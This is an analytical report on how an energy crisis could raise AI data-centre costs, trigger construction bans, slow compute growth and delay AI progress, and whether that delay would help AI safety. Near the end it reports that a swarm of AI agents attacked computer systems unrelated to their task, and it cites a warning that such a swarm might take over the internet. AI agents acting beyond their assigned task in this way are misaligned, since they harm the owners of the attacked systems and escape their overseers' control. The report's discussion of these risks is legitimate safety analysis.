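A rise of two percentage points in the interest rate costs a new American data centre about as much as a doubling of its electricity price. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of servers costs $44 billion to build, of which $30 billion goes on computing equipment. Suppose the owner borrows the full amount, and repays the equipment loan over five years and the rest over fifteen. Each loan has the same payment every year:

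yearly payment = amount borrowed × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. The two payments total $8.85 billion a year at 7% interest and $9.15 billion at 8%. Epoch AI, using slightly different assumptions, estimates that such a site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The table compares the extra cost with that estimate.

| Change | Extra cost a year | Rise in annual cost |
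|---|---|---|
| Interest rate rises from 7% to 8% | $0.3 billion | 3.5% |
| Interest rate rises from 7% to 9% | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Interest rate rises from 7% to 12% | $1.5 billion | 18% |
| Electricity price doubles from 8.34 cents per kWh | $0.6 billion | 7% |

Interest rates matter less relative to electricity prices at sites where electricity is expensive. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts the electricity bill of a gigawatt-scale site at $1.3 billion a year if power costs 15 cents per kWh. Doubling that bill would cost as much as raising the interest rate by more than four percentage points.

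The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.15% in late October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.15%, Tightening the Squeeze on Borrowers* (2026). It had been about 0.65 points lower for much of the year. If data-centre borrowing costs rose by the same amount, the annual cost of a new site rose by a little over 2%. On a fixed budget, that would delay the growth of AI computing by about nine days, even if energy caused the whole rise in yields. Costs wouldn't rise for sites that already had fixed-rate loans.

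The effect could be much larger if investors stopped providing money. Suppose the four companies would have had to spend $1 trillion in 2027 to keep AI computing growing 2.6-fold a year, but they spend $730 billion, the same as the year before, and the rest of the industry cuts back by the same proportion. The industry would add 27% fewer new chips that year, and total computing at the end of the year would be 17% lower, or about ten weeks behind where it would have been. A second year of flat spending would make the gap much wider.

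### Why AI shares fell in autumn 2026

The energy crisis did not stop American shares from rising for most of the year. They were near record highs about a hundred days after the strait closed, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, set a new record on 6 October. Then AI shares began to fall:

- In mid-October, investors took CoreWeave's troubles as a warning about other data-centre companies that rely on debt.
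- On 29 October, Alphabet fell 12.6%, its largest one-day fall ever. It had just reported record capital spending and negative free cash flow, even though its cloud revenue had doubled, as Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, describes.
- On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9.3%. The companies in the Nasdaq-100 index lost roughly $2.3 trillion of market value, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.
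- On 20 November, the Nasdaq fell another 5.3% and an index of chip companies fell 10.7%.

AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) lists three worries behind the sell-off on 5 November: borrowing had become expensive, AI shares might be in a bubble, and the election results might lead governments to halt data-centre construction. Energy prices contributed to expensive borrowing through inflation, and electricity bills contributed to the worry about a construction halt. Some falls had nothing to do with energy. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that technology shares slipped in September after AI executives called for the industry to slow down. In November, Nvidia's shares fell because of a scandal involving its co-founder, Jensen Huang.

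Spending plans don't yet show whether the fall in share prices will affect investment, because the four companies published their latest figures at the end of October, before the worst losses. A low share price doesn't directly stop Microsoft from building, but it makes raising money by selling shares harder for a company like CoreWeave or an AI developer without large profits. Anthropic still completed the largest share offering in history on 19 November. Its shares fell 9.1% the next day but stayed above the offer price.

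### Have data centres raised household bills?

In 2025, before the Iran war began, American retail electricity prices rose by almost 7%, twice the rate of inflation, according to Chatham House's *US energy prices were set to rise long before the Iran war* (2026). It attributes the rise to data centres, growing gas exports, tariffs on metals, an ageing grid, storm and wildfire damage, and the Trump administration's cancellation of wind projects. In some American markets, data centres could raise prices by as much as 25% by 2030.

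Crooks judged in mid-2026 that growing demand had had little effect on American power prices nationally, but was becoming significant in some areas, including PJM's. The best figures come from PJM, where the market monitor attributed $6.3 billion in July's capacity auction to data centres. Spread evenly over the 67 million people PJM serves, that would be about $94 each for the year. Households would pay less than that directly, since businesses use much of the electricity, but they may pay some of the rest through higher prices in shops.

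In parts of New Jersey, residential bills rose by 20%, and electricity became a central issue in the state's 2025 election for governor. Crosier and colleagues note that capacity costs are only part of a bill, which also covers the electricity itself and the wires that carry it. Data centres are therefore not responsible for all of the 20% increase.

In Crosier and colleagues' model of the Texas grid, the average wholesale price doubles from 3 to 6 cents per kWh in ten years if data centres keep arriving and nobody builds new power plants. Other customers use less as a result. If builders add enough new supply, the price falls instead. The model assumes that other customers stop buying if the price reaches 7 cents, while data centres continue up to 15 cents. This probably understates how much data centres would pay in a severe shortage, since an AI site could stay profitable at several times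 15 cents.

More demand can also lower bills, because the cost of the existing grid is divided among more customers. Chatham House accepts this in principle, but argues that bills would fall only if data centres used less power at peak times, and that the United States lacks the policies to make them do so.

### From higher bills to bans

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data-centre construction. Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) also lists pollution as a concern.

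Bans in forty towns can't do much to stop a national industry, because the United States has more than 3,000 counties and a developer turned away by one can apply to another. Moving still delays the project, since the developer has to find land and power again. A year's delay reduces a data centre's value more than a doubling of the electricity price would, so even a ban that only moves a project can cost its owner a lot of money.

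State governments could do much more. By mid-2026, legislatures in 14 states had debated bans on new data centres, including Democratic New York and Republican Oklahoma. Texas matters most, because developers plan about 100 GW of data centres there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, newly elected to the US Senate from Texas, has called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The exemption may cost the state $3.3 billion.

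Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028, according to Reuters. If US computing capacity would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold that year, losing all of the threatened capacity would leave the total 18% lower at the end of the year, or about 11 weeks behind. This is the worst case, since developers could move some projects to other states or abroad, and a pause might end in time for others to open.

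Cheaper electricity probably would not end the opposition. Wholesale power in Texas costs only about 3 cents per kWh, yet campaigners there complained that the state was giving tax breaks to data centres while closing schools. Many voters also distrust AI itself. Expensive energy probably strengthens opposition that would exist anyway.

AI companies can try to win back support by paying for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. In March 2026, the leading companies promised to do this by signing the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The pledge is voluntary, and Chatham House notes that no federal body checks whether the companies' agreements with utilities protect other customers. The governors of New Jersey and Pennsylvania have published their own plans to keep data centres from raising household bills.

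The companies could afford to keep the promise. If a 1 GW site needed $1 billion of grid upgrades and its owner repaid the cost over 30 years at 7% interest, the payments would be about $81 million a year, roughly 1% of the cost of owning and running the site. But Crooks explains that even full payment wouldn't shield households completely, because utilities normally spread grid costs across all their customers. And if data centres drive up the price of transformers or natural gas, no regulator can charge that increase to a particular site.

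An electricity shortage could turn the public against data centres much faster than rising bills would. The chief executive of Exelon, America's largest utility, has warned that parts of the country could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027. If homes lost power while one nearby kept running, politicians would come under strong pressure to block new data centres.

### Was it energy or doubt about AI?

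If AI investment falls in 2027, energy may get too much of the blame, because high fuel prices and doubts about AI's profits arrived in the same year. The two should leave different evidence:

| Evidence | If energy is the cause | If investors doubt AI's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Rise with inflation | Fall as investors buy safe bonds |
| Shares outside technology | Fall too, especially those of heavy fuel users | Hold up better than AI shares |
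| Rent for AI chips | Stays high, because customers still want computing | Falls, because customers want less |
| Location of cancelled projects | Mostly where energy is expensive or scarce | Everywhere |
| Timing | Follows oil and gas prices | Follows company results and failed financing |

Evidence from October mostly points to doubt about AI. In mid-October, high inflation figures raised two-year American interest rates by 0.2 percentage points, but news of CoreWeave's problems reversed the whole rise within hours (Smith, 2026, *THINK Ahead*). Ten-year yields followed the same pattern, falling to 5.10% despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*).

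The fall on 5 November is harder to interpret. Oil rose 3.9% that day, which fits an energy effect, but the ten-year yield fell. Yields can also fall when investors expect an energy crisis to cause a recession. The evidence was clearer on 20 November. Oil hardly moved, and most shares outside technology rose while chip companies lost more than a tenth of their value, according to Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*.

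The American economy has also held up better than one would expect if energy were the main problem. In early November 2026, employers were still adding jobs faster than economists had forecast. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie had projected in mid-2026 that a disruption lasting until the end of the year would cause a global recession. That projection hasn't been fully tested, because Gulf oil exports have recovered much further than in that scenario.

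Share prices reflect all of investors' worries together, so they can't settle the question. Chip rents and the spending plans that companies announce in early 2027 will be more informative. If companies cut their plans while chip rents stay high, the likely causes are expensive borrowing, scarce power or construction bans. If rents collapse as well, customers probably want less computing than the companies expected.

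## How much would a shortage of computing delay AI progress?

A shortage that put the supply of computing six months behind its trend would probably delay new AI capabilities by between six weeks and six months. The range is wide because nobody knows how fast AI companies could keep improving their methods with less computing to test them on. Most of the delay would come from running fewer experiments. The final training of a new model is least at risk, since it now takes a small share of a frontier company's computing.

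### From compute to time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks that agents can complete more reliably are much shorter. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

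Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute used to develop frontier models also grew steadily. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

Their model starts from effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips:

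effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. They also find that the relationship is close to a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, about 37%. This gives:

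growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Growth rates here are continuously compounded, so halving the rate turns growth of 2.6-fold a year into 1.6-fold a year, since 1.6 × 1.6 is about 2.6.

The model then has to explain where algorithmic efficiency comes from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of research, in which:

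yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × experimental compute^λ

Here λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by efficiency shows that its growth rate is proportional to experimental compute^λ ÷ efficiency^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

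growth in efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute

If a company devotes constant shares of its research compute to training and experiments, both terms in the earlier equation are proportional to growth in total compute, so the time horizon's growth is too. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's total compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate.

The boldest assumption is that research depends on experiments and not on people. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by adding researchers as a separate input. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, OpenAI's recent rate, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

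### How well does the model fit?

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family differ in size but use almost the same methods, so differences in their time horizons should come from compute alone. The test used 30 data points spanning a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single power law explained 91% of the variation.

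The largest models did slightly worse than the power law predicts. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which uses compute inefficiently for the largest one. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%, though a slight levelling off remained.

This test supports only the less controversial half of the model, which is that more compute lengthens the time horizon when methods stay the same. It doesn't show that methods improve in proportion to compute. The evidence for that claim is the historical record, in which compute, staff and time horizons all grew steadily. Any two steady trends are proportional to each other, so the record can't show which one drove the others.

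AI progress has also become less steady. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. If compute growth did not speed up to match, something else was responsible.

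### Two years of slower growth

Suppose an energy shock cuts the growth of compute by a third for two years, from 2.6-fold a year to 1.9-fold. If the model is right, those two years bring only 16 months' worth of progress, and AI ends up eight months behind:

delay = share of growth lost × length of the slowdown

METR's estimate of how fast the time horizon doubles has changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months. The delay would still be eight months, but it reduces capability more when the time horizon doubles faster. The slowdown would leave AI able to complete tasks 45% as long as it otherwise could if the doubling time is seven months, and 25% as long if it is four months.

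Most criticism of METR's measure doesn't affect the eight-month figure either. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

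*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on a strict power law between compute and time horizon. But if compute returns to its old growth rate after two years, it follows its old path eight months late. In the model, algorithmic efficiency eventually does the same, so every later capability arrives eight months late whatever the exact relationship is.

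### When growth never recovers

A permanent slowdown in compute growth sets AI progress back much more because the delay keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in 2025, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. If the past trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With the slower spending, it would reach that level in 2033. The delay is seven years for completing month-long tasks 80% of the time, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the progress towards it happens during the slow period.

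These results depend on the power law. If each doubling of compute helps a little less than the last, as the largest Llama models weakly suggest, the delays are longer. In that version of the forecast, even the ability to complete week-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

The dates already look too late. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that the model had reached about that level. If time horizons had doubled every seven months since GPT-5, the figure would have been less than six hours. If the time horizon was 16 hours in May and doubles every four months, it will reach a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. A slowdown that began in 2028 would then come too late to affect this milestone.

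AI's usefulness at work may not track METR's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones and some that require judgement. In one task, according to Newsroom America, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the tasks that AI completes in those companies' own work are 33 and 41 times shorter than the extrapolations suggest. If the remaining obstacle is judgement rather than raw ability, a shortage of compute might delay practical uses by more or less than it delays the time horizon.

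### Do algorithms matter more than compute?

In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that seem hard to reconcile with a model of AI progress in which compute drives everything. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

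For comparison, EPRI estimates that training Grok 3, from February 2025, took 4 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic's recent models are far more capable, yet most of them used less than a quarter as much compute. The largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, as a commenter points out under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure for Anthropic's models covers all of their training, including reinforcement learning.

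*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) also includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored only 137, against o3's 149. Companies can therefore make much better models without improving the pretrained model they start from. Reinforcement learning also needs compute, so these comparisons don't show that algorithms alone caused the gains.

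Whitfill and colleagues' own results imply that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. EPRI puts growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year. By those estimates, algorithms supplied nearly half of the growth in effective compute even before the recent acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues also claim that algorithms improve at this rate only because companies keep adding compute for experiments, and Kaplan's figures don't contradict that.

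### The energy in one training run

A training run of 10^26 operations needs surprisingly little electricity. An H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 35% of that, a plausible rate for a large run, then:

chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 79 million

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 1.26 kWh per chip-hour, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the run takes about 100 GWh. It would take 140 GWh if the chips ran at 25% of their maximum computing speed, or 70 GWh at 50%. Newer chips would use less energy.

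A training run that uses 100 GWh over 100 days draws an average of 42 MW, about 2% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI's data centres could draw at the end of 2025. A company of that size could lose 90% of its power and still complete the run if the chips it kept running were well enough connected. If training a frontier model continues to take about 10^26 operations, nobody will need the 4–16 GW training runs that Epoch AI forecast for 2030.

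The run would also cost little compared with what a frontier AI company spends on computing. At $2 per chip-hour, 79 million chip-hours cost about $160 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and one such run would take less than 2% of that.

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic spends most of its money on it, which would be a waste if algorithms made compute unimportant. Companies need compute for experiments, generating training data, reinforcement learning and serving customers. A power shortage would affect these uses, while a cap on the size of single training runs would leave nearly all of them untouched.

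### What would companies cut?

Suppose a company divides its compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, with half for customers, 45% for experiments and other research, and 5% for final training runs. It then loses a fifth of its compute and decides not to reduce the amount used for final runs.

The effect on research depends on how well researchers can manage with fewer experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

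speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

The table applies it to the company's experiments, assuming that the number of researchers stays the same.

| What the company cuts | Size of the cut | Slowdown in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 40% | None |
| Customers and experiments equally | 21% | 10% |
| Experiments only | 44% | 23% |

The slowdown is smaller than the cut because researchers with less compute can drop their least promising experiments first. If they were already running only essential ones, progress could slow by as much as the full 44% in the last row.

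A company would probably first cut compute for free users and for research unlikely to pay off soon. Cutting paying customers' compute by 40% would protect research for a while, but it would also reduce the revenue that pays for next year's chips. Anthropic has less room to protect research this way because it spends under a third of its compute on customers. If it lost a fifth of its compute, it would have to cut customers' compute by more than 60% to make up the loss. Outsiders might be able to see such choices as they happen if companies regularly reported how they allocate compute, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

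The richest companies could also outbid others for computing, but this would help less if they all did it at once. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You, which suggests both can raise it quickly. Some of that growth may reflect higher rents rather than more computing.

Some research needs little compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of a 10^26-operation run, so any AI company could run such experiments even in the worst shortage.

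Small experiments can miss useful methods, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help small models little but big models a lot. A company short of compute might reject such a method after testing it only in a small model. Patel and Han's results also imply that efficiency improves only about 1.9-fold a year, well below Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold. The difference may come partly from methods that work best at large scale, and partly from reinforcement learning and unpublished techniques, which Patel and Han left out.

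### Can AI researchers escape the limit?

AI now does much of the research at frontier companies, which could weaken the link between chips and progress. METR spent several months studying this at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

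It is hard to judge how much to rely on that last finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The bottleneck we would most want to know about is compute for experiments.

Cotra's arithmetic suggests that a shortage of computing does hold research back. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and growth in compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra estimates about ten times, because ideas become harder to find as research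 speeds up. This is close to the twelvefold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff report. So a roughly tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, also argues from an engineer's perspective that AI can write and debug an experiment in hours, but the experiment still needs time on a cluster.

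Tadepalli argues that even the doubling depended heavily on chips. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company gains more from each extra chip and has reason to buy more. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but that share falls below half when Tadepalli counts the extra compute for experiments separately.

Automated research may be more vulnerable to a power shortage than human research. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that halves its experiments but keeps its human staff slows its software progress by 27%. AI agents also need chips, so if they do nearly all the work, halving the company's research compute halves the labour as well as the experiments. Progress then slows by half, though it may still be faster than people working alone could achieve.

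The strongest reason to think a computing shortage might not delay progress much is the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough that each improvement speeds up the next, without additional chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume such an explosion won't happen, and say that their model stops applying if it does. Davidson thinks methods that only work at large scale are probably not a significant obstacle to it, given how companies seem to measure their progress. McCandlish also expects that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more algorithmic research. If so, an energy shock before the explosion could delay it, but one after it had begun might make little difference.

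### Three energy shocks compared

The table gives the estimated delay from each of three possible shocks. The estimates are this report's own calculations, and they assume that the world's AI computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year.

The high end of each delay is the full lag in computing, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies in the long run. The low end assumes that a shortage doesn't slow algorithmic progress. Based on the growth rates above, training compute directly accounted for about half of past progress. If better algorithms alone have since doubled the pace, compute's share is now about a quarter, so the low-end delay is about a quarter of the lag in computing.

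| Scenario | Largest loss of computing | Lag in computing | Delay to new capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices double permanently | 6.5% | 4 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| A third of new capacity opens two years late | 28% | 18 weeks | 5–18 weeks |
| Chip output halves for six months | 19% | 12 weeks | 3–12 weeks |

The price scenario assumes typical American data centres and fixed budgets. The resulting delay is shorter than the one Anthropic chose at the end of November, when it postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心.

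In the second scenario, long waits for grid connections delay a third of all new capacity by two years, starting now. Without the delays, capacity would grow 6.8-fold in two years. With them, a third of that added capacity would be missing at the end of the two years, leaving total capacity 28% lower. The gap stays at 28% as long as the delays continue. If they affect only the sites due in the next two years, the gap closes by the end of the fourth year.

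A fuel shortage in Taiwan could cause the third scenario. The scenario assumes that factories then return to their originally planned output, which shrinks the lag to about four weeks within a year. If the shortage also delays new factories, the lag lasts longer.

A single company's delay could be much shorter or longer than these figures. A company with enough money might pay for the computing it needs despite a shortage and lose almost no time. One that depended on a few sites that opened late could fall further behind than the industry as a whole, and might lose its place at the frontier to a rival with better access to power.

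## Would a slowdown caused by energy help or hurt safety?

An energy shock would probably change AI safety only a little, for better or worse. A delay helps most if it comes when AI is close to dangerous abilities, slows every leading developer by a similar amount, and leaves few chips idle. Nobody can time or aim an energy shock, so it would meet all three conditions only by luck. Late grid connections in the United States, probably the most likely shock, would slightly harm safety if Chinese developers kept going at full speed.

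### What is extra time worth?

The case for delay rests mainly on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and Amodei now thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The energy shocks compared in the last section would give researchers at most 18 extra weeks.

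Delay also has costs. People keep dying of diseases that safe, very capable AI might cure, and other threats to civilisation, such as engineered pandemics, don't go away. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, weighs these costs against the benefits. In simplified form, a delay is worthwhile if:

fall in AI risk during the delay > other risks in that time that safe AI would have removed

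Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. For a three-month delay, the range is 0.025 to 0.25 points.

Carlsmith thinks a well-run slowdown would easily pass this test for at least its first few years. An energy shock might not, because the test assumes that people use the time for safety. During an energy crisis, governments would be busy with blackouts and inflation, and might pay less attention to AI than usual. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. If so, a delay does little good unless it changes some of those choices.

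### Safety research needs chips too

A shortage of computing slows some safety work along with everything else. The amount of work that researchers finish in time is:

safety work done before AI becomes dangerous = time available × speed of safety research

Suppose a dangerous capability would have arrived in 12 months, and an energy shortage delays it to 15. Lawmakers, who don't need chips, get 25% more time. Safety researchers who need chips get more done before the capability arrives only if they keep working at more than 80% of their normal speed. At 60%, they would finish nine months' worth of work in the 15 months, a quarter less than without the shortage.

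During an energy shortage, companies might well cut safety research more than their other work. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that if frontier companies' total computing grew more slowly, they could still keep their training runs growing for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Computing for experiments, including many safety studies, would then become harder to get. Companies may also put new models ahead of safety studies because customers are much more likely to notice a late model than a missing study.

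A computing shortage could hurt safety research more as AI takes over more of the work. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the alignment work because human researchers are scarce and slow. A shortage would then reduce both the labour and the experiments, as it would in other automated research.

An energy shortage would probably hurt safety researchers outside the AI companies first, because universities and nonprofits can't pay as much for computing as OpenAI can. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* expects computing to stay somewhat scarce until higher prices bring demand into line with supply. Outside researchers could still do work that needs few chips, such as studying small models or drafting standards.

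It would be easier to predict the overall effect if the reports on computing that Anthropic has proposed listed safety research separately.

### Two models of compute overhang

The best-known objection to slowing AI is that progress might speed up afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and nobody stopped them. It compares two simple models of what happens when a restriction on training ends:

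- Progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-month halt makes every later capability six months late.
- Progress catches up with where it would have been, so companies make the six months of missed progress in a short burst.

AI Impacts thinks AI progress would partly catch up after a halt to where it would otherwise have been. Full catch-up is unlikely because companies learn from experience. For example, a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI also speeds up its own development by earning revenue, attracting investors and helping with research, and a halt weakens all of these effects.

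AI progress would probably catch up somewhat after an energy shortage, because chip designs and training methods would keep improving during it. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to better algorithms. If researchers kept finding better algorithms during the shortage, companies could apply many of them at once when computing power became plentiful.

But a power shortage also slows the search for better algorithms, because that search needs computing power too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this dependence on compute one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. An energy shock should therefore create less overhang than a legal limit on the size of training runs. Under such a limit, companies could still use the rest of their chips to look for better methods, whereas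 a power shortage would leave them fewer chips for everything.

History is little help in choosing between the two models. A good parallel would be a technology with something like training compute that grew steadily until an outside event stopped it, and AI Impacts doubts that there is one. The chips of the 1970s don't qualify because they kept improving through both oil shocks.

### When a delay matters most

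According to AI Impacts, time is most valuable when AI is close to dangerous capabilities, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the danger. The blogger felipecalerof calls this period the critical window in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* A short pause before the window may gain nothing, and could even make the window shorter.

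A made-up example shows why. Suppose AI advances one level a month, and preparation is most useful between levels 3 and 9. Without a halt, AI spends six months in that range. The table shows how a six-month halt changes that time, depending on when it starts and how progress resumes.

| When the halt starts | Old rate resumes | Catches up within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, before the window | 6 months | 2 months |
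| Level 5, inside the window | 12 months | 9 months |

If the halt comes early and companies then catch up, AI passes through the window at three times its normal speed. A halt inside the window adds useful time in both models, because researchers can study dangerous or nearly dangerous systems while progress has stopped.

An energy shock can start at any time, and some, such as one that stops Taiwan's chip factories, would take months to affect AI. A shock that began inside the window might therefore slow AI only after the window had passed.

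The period when a delay would help safety most may already have begun. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, a delay in early 2027 would help safety much more than one in 2023 would have.

But felipecalerof points out that people in a critical window probably won't know they are in one. Staying in the window longer also gives thieves more time to steal dangerous models and less careful developers more time to build their own.

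### Which shocks leave an overhang?

The size of the overhang depends on what piles up during the shortage. If factories keep making chips but data centres can't get power, the chips pile up. Few chips pile up this way today, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies to sign longer contracts or make their own chips. Either change could fix delivery dates in advance and leave chips in warehouses if the power is late.

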